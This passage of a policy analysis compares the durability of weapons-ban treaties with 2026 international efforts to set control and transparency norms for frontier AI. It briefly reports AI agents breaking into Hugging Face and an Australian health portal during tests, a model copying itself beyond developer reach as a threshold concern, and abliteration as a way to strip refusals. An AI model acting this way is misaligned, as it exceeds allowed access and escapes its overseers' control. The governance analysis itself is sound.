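The Monitor attributes this build-up to the war in Ukraine, doubts about American commitments to allies and uncertainty over China's intentions. The treaty did not cause it, and arsenals could conceivably have grown faster without the ban, but no nuclear-armed government has given the treaty as a reason for building fewer weapons. There is less sign of influence here than with landmines, where American officials explained their policy partly by reference to the mine ban.

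Supporters have a better case that the treaty has influenced what governments say about using nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. Five months later the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The members may have helped to make such language normal. But Russia's threats over Ukraine had also alarmed many governments outside the treaty, and the taboo on using nuclear weapons is decades older than the treaty. It is also much easier for nuclear-armed states to condemn the use of these weapons than to accept that nobody should have them.

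The treaty has not changed its members' military conduct much either. The Monitor found that 152 states complied with all the treaty's prohibitions in 2025, including 53 that had neither signed nor joined it. The NPT already barred every member of the ban from having nuclear weapons. Two members had once possessed them, but South Africa dismantled its own around 1990, and Kazakhstan had returned the last of its inherited Soviet warheads to Russia by 1995. Members did add a promise never to rely on another state's nuclear weapons, which would matter most if one of them later wanted an ally's nuclear protection.

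### Verification and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Critics object that the treaty would be hard to enforce if a nuclear-armed state joined. The state would have to take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them by a deadline, which members later set at no more than ten years. But the treaty does not specify which "competent international authority" would verify the destruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. It does require the state to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, to ensure that it does not divert civilian material into new weapons.

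Supporters reply that they could hardly design inspections of nuclear warheads without the only governments that know how to build and dismantle them, and that members can appoint the authority later. This reasonably explains the gap, but it does not make the treaty more attractive to a state considering disarmament. The Red Cross argued that a landmine ban could work without strict verification. That argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because a state would gain very little by hiding a few mines but could threaten its disarmed neighbours by hiding a few warheads.

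NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that opponents also consider the treaty divisive and say it could undermine the NPT. They fear that governments frustrated with slow disarmament will put their effort into the ban and neglect the NPT, whose inspections and near-universal membership have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Supporters see the ban as a way to carry out the NPT's promise of disarmament.

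The NPT is in difficulty. Disputes stymied its 2026 review conference (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026), and *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and civilian nuclear energy. But earlier reviews also failed in 2005, before the humanitarian initiative began, in 2015 over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East, and in 2022 because Russia objected to language on a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

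No state has left the NPT to join the ban. Recent debate about acquiring nuclear weapons has been most intense in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, all of which reject the ban and rely on American protection. If the NPT loses members in the next few years, the ban is unlikely to be the reason.

### The first review conference

The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then the treaty had 75 members, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Forty-six countries attended as observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

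The treaty's 75 members are about 38% of the states that could join, more than the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that norms start to tip. Membership passed one-third in 2022, but other states have not rushed to join, with only one new member in 2025 and one more in 2026. Membership could still grow somewhat, since 41 states that have not signed vote for the treaty at the UN. But 44 vote against it, 33 of them in Europe. The states with something to give up, whose support the norm's founders needed, have stayed out.

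Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), and calls on every state outside the treaty to join. It also calls on the nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as they introduce AI into command and early-warning systems. They would give up much less by doing this than by disarming, and the presidents of the United States and China had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

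In their most practical decision, members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and organisations offering help. More than 2,000 test explosions have taken place since 1945. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, two members with former test sites, had led the preparatory work. The conference postponed a proposed international trust fund, so the programme has no guaranteed funding.

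ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, argued that the conference had already influenced nuclear-armed states that stayed away. The United Kingdom had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims that same week. The timing suggests some influence, but veterans in Britain and test victims in French Polynesia had campaigned at home for decades. Both governments could also meet these demands without giving up any warheads.

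## Whether a norm survives when its members feel threatened

A norm is durable if it keeps shaping conduct after its members have strong reasons to break it. For years, the landmine and cluster munitions bans offered little evidence of durability, because few of their members expected an invasion. Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine in February 2022 changed that expectation for the states along Russia's western border. Since March 2025, Lithuania has left both the Cluster Munitions Convention and the Mine Ban Treaty, four other states have left the Mine Ban Treaty, and Ukraine claims to have suspended it for the rest of the war.

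A state violates a norm when it does what the norm forbids while still bound by it, as Ukraine did by laying mines. A state that withdraws lawfully gives notice, waits and leaves, so what it does afterwards breaks no promise. The norm can survive both, just as theft does not become acceptable because some people steal. It decays when states no longer feel they have to excuse the forbidden act and others no longer object to it. Detecting decay therefore requires looking at how the remaining members react as well as at who has left.

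### The withdrawals

| State | Treaty | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster Munitions Convention | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Mine Ban Treaty | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Mine Ban Treaty | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
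| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

According to the Arms Control Association, Baltic and Polish ministers issued a joint statement in March 2025 recommending that their countries leave the mine treaty, and Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. All five governments cited the danger from Russia or, in words quoted by ABC News, the "security situation in our region". Lithuania had already given much the same reason for leaving the Cluster Munitions Convention.

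In *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, Toombs (2026) summarises the military case for leaving before arguing against it. Mines are cheap and can slow an attacker while reinforcements arrive. Russia uses them, so a neighbour that has given them up may feel exposed. Supporters of withdrawal also think a total ban is too rigid now that some mines destroy themselves.

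Toombs, who works for a charity that clears mines, replies that both armies in Ukraine have breached minefields when they had the right equipment and training. Minefields can also trap the defenders, and the treaty already allows explosives that a soldier sets off by remote control. But Toombs accepts that mines can delay an advance. A small country that depends on allied troops arriving in time may want that delay.

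The mine ban treaty's exit clause may have encouraged governments to leave early. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but under Article 20, quoted in JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty* (2025), a state "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months run out stays bound until the conflict ends. This prevents an army from dropping the ban during a war, but it also means a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace, or it may not be able to leave until the war ends.

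Before the withdrawals, 97% of NATO members and every EU country belonged to the mine treaty, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). About 81% of each group now belongs. In 2026, no other member left either treaty, and no state that had left rejoined. In December, Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counted only the five departures from the mine treaty.

### Ukraine's attempted suspension

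Ukraine could not use the exit clause because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty from the 17th, and according to a draft law, the suspension would last until the war with Russia ended. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* reports that 299 of the 334 members of parliament present backed the suspension and no party objected.

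The treaty does not mention suspension, so Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend or leave a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". According to Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), Ukraine argues that it could not have foreseen the invasion because, when it joined the mine treaty, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised not to use force against it. The foreign ministry also said that Russia gained an advantage from its mass use of mines and that the ban restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

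Human Rights Watch answers that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Ukraine knew it was accepting a rule for wartime, even if it did not foresee this war. The Vienna Convention also excludes the outbreak of hostilities between states from its rule on changed circumstances. Human Rights Watch campaigns for the ban, but its legal case looks strong. If a state at war cannot leave the treaty, it would be odd to let it escape the same obligations by calling the step a suspension.

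Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the other members that filed formal objections, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At their annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" but imposed no penalty.

After reports that Ukrainian forces had used rockets to scatter mines around the city of Izium in 2022, Ukraine's government said it was investigating. By the time UN News reported signs of new use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones, the government was claiming a legal right to set the mine ban aside. This change is some evidence that the norm has weakened, although a government that thought the norm no longer mattered would not have needed a legal argument.

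### American policy since 2025

On 2 December 2025, a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the Pentagon's new name, removed the rule limiting American use of anti-personnel mines to Korea. Regional commanders can now approve their use anywhere in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The armed forces will destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work, whereas the earlier policy was to destroy all those not needed to defend South Korea, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

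The memorandum did keep one old restriction. American forces still may not use mines that stay live indefinitely, and every mine they arm must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. This concession has survived even under presidents who rejected the rest of the norm, as Bower's account of rhetorical entrapment would predict. It is also easy to keep for an army that expects to move quickly.

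The memorandum ordered a review to produce a permanent policy within 90 days. In March 2026, around that deadline, images from Iran appeared to show American mines. CBS News could not verify them, and US Central Command declined to comment. Three weapons experts consulted by the investigative group Bellingcat identified the mines as BLU-91/Bs, which the American Gator system scatters from the air. These are anti-vehicle mines, so the treaty does not ban them. In its April *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was.

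### Did the ban hold only where it was easy?

On one reading, the norm bound only states that did not need the weapon. The best evidence for this is the response of the mine treaty's members that border Russia. When Russia invaded Ukraine, there were eight, including Russia's ally Belarus. Of the other seven, five have left, Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, and only Norway still accepts all its obligations. The five departures are just 3% of the 166 members the treaty had before, but all five were among the members most exposed to Russia.

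Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines, according to the Arms Control Association, so they want more than the legal option to use them. The five states joined the treaty between 2003 and 2012, when the risk of war with Russia seemed much lower, and left when it rose, as realists would expect.

The evidence for the other reading, that the norm is holding, is weaker than it looks. More than 150 states have stayed, but most of them do not expect an invasion. Those leaving still felt they had to justify themselves and promise restraint, but the justifications prove little because Article 20 requires a departing state to give a "full explanation" of its reasons.

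Promises of restraint are more informative, because the treaty does not require them. The Baltic and Polish ministers said jointly that their countries would still follow humanitarian law and protect civilians. But all five states remain bound by the CCW's weaker rules on mines, so they promised little beyond what the law already required of them. Their conduct will be a better test. If they keep their mines in storage in peacetime and refuse to export them, the norm still has some effect on them.

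Lebanon is the best example for the second reading. It joined the treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, after its government had cited security as an obstacle for more than twenty years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). However, Lebanon has never produced mines and has to clear thousands of them every year. A threatened government may therefore support a ban if it sees the weapon mainly as a danger to its own people, whereas the Baltic governments see mines as a way to defend a border.

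The five also followed the treaty's rules for leaving. They gave notice and waited the required six months, and the *Landmine Monitor* does not list any of them as a user of mines. The ten member governments whose armed opponents lay mines have stayed in the treaty and apparently have not laid mines themselves. The ban has therefore restrained some states at war. It has been much less effective with states that fear invasion by a stronger army, and the first reading fits those states better.

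Members mildly disapproved of the withdrawals. At least 22 expressed concern, according to Human Rights Watch, and at their December meeting members recorded their "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak, while other delegations acknowledged the departing states' fears. Heslop and Pabley, two UN officials working in Ukraine, went further in *The Lasting Promise of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. They write that it is hard to fault desperate decisions by a country under invasion, and they want to keep cooperating with governments that leave so that they can return later.

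That approach may be the best way to bring the five back, but it also makes it easier for the next government that feels threatened to leave. The law offers little further protection, since Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* doubts that customary law, which can bind states without a treaty, would hold Finland or Lithuania to the ban after they left. Lithuania has left two treaties, and leaving one may make it easier to leave another, although its fear of Russia is enough to explain both exits.

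### Dependence as a threat in AI

Any norm that lagging states agree on among themselves is likely to have the same weakness. The members closest to a threat have the strongest reason to leave, and their restraint often matters most. For AI, the threat could be economic dependence or losing access to models. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 showed foreign governments how suddenly they could lose a service. A country whose banks and hospitals run on an American model might hesitate to demand outside inspections if the company or the US government objected.

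Russia's neighbours left the mine treaty without Russia having to ask, and Russia gained nothing obvious from their leaving. In AI, the leading states could gain directly if a norm's supporters gave up, and they control much of what those supporters depend on. They could offer a hesitant government continued access in return for dropping its demands, without threatening anyone. Several governments might give way at about the same time, as Russia's neighbours did, because so many of them rely on the same few companies.

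Departures from an AI norm would also be harder to notice than departures from the mine treaty. A state leaving the treaty has to give notice, explain its reasons and wait six months, during which other members can object. A political declaration usually has no such procedure, so a government can stop asking developers for incident reports and remain on the list of signatories for years. Anyone judging whether an AI norm is durable should therefore check whether governments keep asking for the reports after a developer refuses.

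Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty in January 2026 and launched the Call for Control with Norway eight months later. The two decisions are compatible because Finland wants mines for its long border with Russia but has no frontier AI developer, so it gives up little by asking foreign companies for restraint. Its sponsorship of the Call is therefore weak evidence of what Finland would sacrifice to defend it. Finland would face a harder test if it had to choose between the Call and a model that its companies or armed forces relied on.

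## What lagging states asked of AI developers in 2026

Lagging states made two attempts to set norms for frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control in September, and only political leaders signed it. In November, France hosted talks that led to the Paris Declaration, which AI companies signed alongside governments. Both are political statements without legal force.

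### How the Call for Control came about

In mid-September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Støre, who had started the talks on cluster munitions as foreign minister twenty years earlier, was reacting to warnings from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had also signed an appeal to slow development. Some of the warnings about AI thus came from the people building it, whereas surgeons and aid agencies had to document the harm done by landmines for years before governments accepted their case.

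Støre recruited partners in part by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes to join. Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, whose government wanted the UN Security Council to take up the subject. Leaders and aides in this group thought the United States was reluctant to deal with the risks. Støre said he kept hearing from the American president that only beating China mattered.

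The Call appeared on 21 September, five days after Digi.no published Støre's remarks. The Ottawa Process took about fourteen months and several rounds of meetings to produce a treaty. A short statement of principle can take much less time because it leaves the difficult choices for later.

### The three demands

The first demand is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release. Qualified independent evaluators should also get enough access to assess the risks. A tester who can use only the finished product may learn little about how the model behaves with its safeguards switched off, or whether the company could stop it.

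"Mandatory" is a strange word to use in a demand on companies, because a company that makes testing compulsory for its own staff can later drop the requirement. Only a government can prevent that, and the signatories neither promised to legislate nor asked others to. Some of them are already subject to European Union law on AI, but that law is separate from the Call.

Another problem with the demand is that it concerns testing before deployment, but several of the incidents that alarmed governments happened during testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. A rule on what a company must do before release would not necessarily have made that test safer.

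The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This access matters most to states such as Kenya, which signed but could not easily test a frontier model on its own.

In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a critical account of the industry, reports that OpenAI found out in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was among the first to sign the Call eleven days later. But the Call does not define a serious incident or say how soon a company must report one, so OpenAI could have handled the Medicare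 case the same way without clearly going against it.

The third demand is that all UN members build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. For example, states might agree in advance that a model crosses a threshold if it can copy itself onto other computers without help. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the institution would call a meeting. However, the Call does not specify any thresholds or what states could decide once they met.

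Carney has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Any such institution would need the cooperation of the United States and China to verify anything important, because the most capable models are on American and Chinese companies' computers. The Nuclear Ban Treaty faced a similar difficulty and left the verifying authority for later. The Call went less far and asked states only to explore the idea.

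### The first signatories

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland lists 22 signatories. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives the same count.

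Other accounts give higher country counts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 the next day, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counted 22. Both may have counted people instead of countries, since there are 22 names with von der Leyen and 21 without her. The Call remained open to other leaders, so another may also have joined early on.

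Macron appears in accounts of how the coalition formed, but France was not on the launch list. Britain, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence on 23 September but cautioned that not signing did not mean opposing the principle. By November, France was citing the Call with approval in its own declaration.

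The table below compares the 20 countries with the membership of the three weapons treaties.

| Country | Mine Ban Treaty | Cluster Munitions Convention | Nuclear Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Member | Member | No |
| Bahrain | No | No | No |
| Canada | Member | Member | No |
| Denmark | Member | Member | No |
| Estonia | Left in 2025 | No | No |
| Finland | Left in 2026 | No | No |
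| Germany | Member | Member | No |
| Iceland | Member | Member | No |
| Ireland | Member | Member | Member |
| Kazakhstan | No | No | Member |
| Kenya | Member | Signed only | No |
| Latvia | Left in 2025 | No | No |
| Moldova | Member | Member | No |
| Netherlands | Member | Member | No |
| Norway | Member | Member | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No |
| South Africa | Member | Member | Member |
| Spain | Member | Member | No |
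| Türkiye | Member | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No |
| **Members** | **13 of 20** | **11 of 20** | **3 of 20** |

Among these countries, 55% belong to the Cluster Munitions Convention, close to the worldwide share of 57%. For the Mine Ban Treaty, the share is 65%, compared with 82% worldwide, but it would be 80% if Estonia, Finland and Latvia had not left. The gap is largest for the nuclear treaty, to which only 15% of the signatories belong, compared with 38% of all states.

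The main reason is probably that 12 of the 20 rely on American nuclear protection, 11 of them through NATO. The Call therefore drew in governments that the campaign against nuclear weapons had never reached. They can support control of frontier AI without giving up anything they own or rely on for defence, at least while the demands stay this general.

Their alliance with the United States could help, since American officials are used to listening to these governments, but it could also hurt. In 2016, American officials persuaded nearly all of NATO to vote against negotiating a nuclear ban. If the United States opposed the Call as actively, more than half of its first signatories would be exposed to the same kind of pressure.

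Many more countries could also still join the Call. Austria, Mexico and New Zealand helped lead earlier bans without the great powers, but none of them was on the launch list, and neither was any other Latin American country. The list doesn't show whether these governments declined or had not yet been asked. It is short, and the organisers had little time to gather support, so it may mostly reflect whom they knew.

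### The Paris Declaration

Macron hosted the Paris talks at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

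Counts of the signatories differ because governments published the text while others were still joining. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six governments, ten companies and four civil-society signatories, and notes that the list is "being updated". The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the latest official list, published on 10 November, has these nine governments and nine companies:

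- *Governments:* Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- *Companies:* OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears on the Canadian list but not on the Dutch one. The Canadian text also omits one word, "verification", which the Dutch text and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the things that need urgent results. The omission has little practical effect, since none of the commitments that follow mentions verification.

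Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore promised foreign governments things that the US government had not endorsed. Their signatures matter because developers make most of the decisions at issue. How much the companies conceded depends on the wording of their promises.

Developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down any model operations "within their control", even when a model is still in training or only the company's own staff are using it. This is the most direct control norm in either document, and it covers the period before release that the Call leaves out. But the declaration only commits developers to having these mechanisms and doesn't specify when they must use them. "Within their control" also excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded. It arguably excludes a model that has copied itself to computers the developer cannot reach, which is one of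 the cases that worry researchers most.

The promise on outside evaluation is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already invites outside testers can carry on as before, and one that doesn't can argue that testing would not be appropriate. The commitment to disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks has no such conditions, but the companies did not say how much detail they would give, or when.

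In one clause, the signatories commit to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only with standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The clause therefore reinforces demanding national standards but has no effect where there are none, and the US federal government prefers to let frontier developers regulate themselves.

Developers only "acknowledge" the risk from people who remove a model's safeguards. One method, abliteration, alters a model's internal numbers so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The declaration mentions the risk alongside the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral and Black Forest Labs release such models and Hugging Face hosts them, so this looks like another case of participants protecting their own products, as states did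 when they wrote the exceptions to the mine and cluster munitions bans.

The section on incidents starts with a commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but signatories have not agreed on which incidents should trigger a warning. They only "recognize the value" of agreeing on categories of incident, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

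The signatory governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. A foreign government with a trusted channel might have heard about the problem earlier. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, which has not signed, and a promise from Norway or Canada gives them little protection against dismissal or a lawsuit.

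### How much the signatories promised

The next table sorts the clauses of both documents by force and by type of norm. "Both" means a clause could support control as well as transparency.

| Document | Clause | Who acts | Force | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Keep AI under human direction and control | Everyone | Declare | Control |
| Call | Adopt safety protocols, test before release and admit independent evaluators | Companies | Call for | Both |
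| Call | Coordinate common standards | Governments | Call for | Both |
| Call | Share reports of serious incidents | Governments | Call for | Transparency |
| Call | Give all regions access to expertise and evaluation | Governments | Call for | Transparency |
| Call | Create an international institution | UN members | Explore | Both |
| Paris | Set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management | All signatories | Commit | Both |
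| Paris | Publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive | All signatories | Commit | Transparency |
| Paris | Comply with national safety standards | All signatories | Commit | Both |
| Paris | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Commit | Transparency |
| Paris | Support independent evaluation | Developers | Commit, "where appropriate" | Transparency |
| Paris | Build shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Commit | Control |
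| Paris | Work on internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | Commit | Control |
| Paris | Share information and build early-warning systems | All signatories | Commit | Transparency |
| Paris | Offer channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Commit | Transparency |
| Paris | Monitor emerging capabilities and test models internally | Developers | Recognise | Control |
| Paris | Deal with the removal of safeguards | Developers | Acknowledge | Control |
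| Paris | Clarify liability for large-scale damage | Governments | Recognise | Neither |
| Paris | Use incentives to encourage safety | Unspecified | Suggest | Control |
| Paris | Agree on categories of incident | All signatories | Recognise | Transparency |
| Paris | Create a cooperation mechanism for incidents | All signatories | Explore | Transparency |

The signatories of the Call, who are themselves governments and UN members, ask companies, governments and UN members to act but commit to nothing themselves. The Paris signatories made nine commitments, five purely about transparency and two purely about control. This emphasis on transparency may help later, since breaches of transparency norms are easier to detect.

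Neither document sets a deadline, a penalty or a capability threshold at which a company must stop. They also do not schedule a review meeting or name an official to receive complaints. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris text was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants governments to license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets. He also wants to halt the use of AI systems to improve themselves.

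The lack of detail does not rule out success. The first Ottawa declaration on landmines also had no firm deadline until Canada's Lloyd Axworthy set one. But Axworthy could invite governments to sign a ban that was already being developed. The organisers of the Call and the Paris Declaration have not yet announced a negotiation that other governments could join.

### Washington's response

At the UN on 22 September, the day after the launch of the Call, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. But the next day, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

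The White House offered its own arrangement six days later. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting Trump on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan under which companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and give their oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking. The plan also has outside auditors assess the companies' controls and an independent board-level committee review progress.

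Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Officials announced no way to enforce the commitment. According to Görgen, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, not to any public authority. This is the biggest difference from the Call, which also includes outside assessment. Under the American commitment, a foreign government would learn the results only if the company chose to share them.

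The Call and the White House commitment may both have been reactions to the events of that summer. Pressure from the Oslo Process led the United States to support weaker talks on cluster munitions in 2007, and the timing might suggest that the Call had a similar effect, but there are better explanations in this case. Duball attributes the concern over safety partly to a series of security incidents and partly to developers' own calls to slow down. The White House was also moving in this direction before September. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, describe how the president ordered agencies on 2 June to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models.

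OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been discussing an alternative of their own since July, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies should report incidents. If it starts before governments agree on common standards, companies could cite its rules as existing practice, and lagging states would have to argue for changing them. The Paris text already makes outside evaluation depend on existing practices.

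### Beijing's response

China has been more open to international oversight, but on its own terms. It does not oppose oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, and stressed that developing countries should share in AI's benefits. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates that the United States and China had moved further apart by the summer.

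China's position overlaps only partly with the Call's third demand. Both involve the UN and existing mechanisms, but an organisation that spreads access to AI does not have to inspect anyone's models, and accepting UN oversight in principle does not commit China to letting foreign evaluators into its laboratories. China did not sign the Call or the Paris Declaration, and no Chinese company was on the Paris list of 10 November.

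China prefers to work through the UN, so a UN process would give it a reason to take part. It would also give poorer states a voice. But either leading state could block decisions in the Security Council, where both have a veto, and in the many other UN bodies that work by consensus. The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban, though China might like the UN less if the majority started to demand inspections.

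### A UN deadline and the British G20

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address in September. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Call and the Paris Declaration set no deadline. Axworthy's deadline was more credible than Guterres's because his government was ready to host the signing whether or not the great powers came. Guterres cannot force anyone to negotiate, and his term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press.

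Britain may provide a place to negotiate. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The United States and China are both members, so an agreement there would include the two governments that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could weaken or block the text, as happened in the first landmine talks.

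A narrow British text could still be worth having. The G20 was able to condemn nuclear threats in 2022 because doing so required so little of its nuclear-armed members. A shared definition of a serious AI incident might be similarly undemanding, and it would fill a gap in both 2026 documents.

### Effects by December 2026

By early December, the Call was less than three months old and the Paris Declaration less than one month old, so the four tests of effect can give only early results.

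The 20 countries that first signed the Call are about 10% of UN members. Five of them were also among the nine governments on the Paris list of 10 November, so the two documents together cover 24 countries, or 12%. Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate of one-third would require 64. The addition of Britain, France and Japan in November matters more than the small increase in numbers, because each could put money and expertise into testing models. But 15 of the Call's first signatories, including Germany, Singapore and Spain, were not on the Paris list.

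Members have made plans but have changed little so far. In October, Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy (Urke, 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*). On 12 November, Norway and Britain agreed to explore closer cooperation between their AI testing bodies, including sharing knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. Their *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. It also covers military AI and computing infrastructure, so it is as much about using AI as restraining it. Both steps are consistent with the Call, but the governments might have taken them anyway.

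Neither leading state has visibly changed its conduct because of the two documents. The United States still prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies, and China still prefers to work through the UN.

Developers have gone furthest in their formal commitments, since three large American companies signed in Paris, but it is harder to find anything they have done differently as a result. Anthropic disclosed more incidents and restricted internet access during testing in October, before the Paris talks and under pressure from the White House. OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in late and left it off a list of incidents it published days afterwards, which provides a baseline for judging its future conduct. If it tells the next affected government within a day or two and publishes the case without prompting, that would be the first sign that a promise to share timely information had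 changed what a leading developer does.

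## Mechanisms that can carry over to AI

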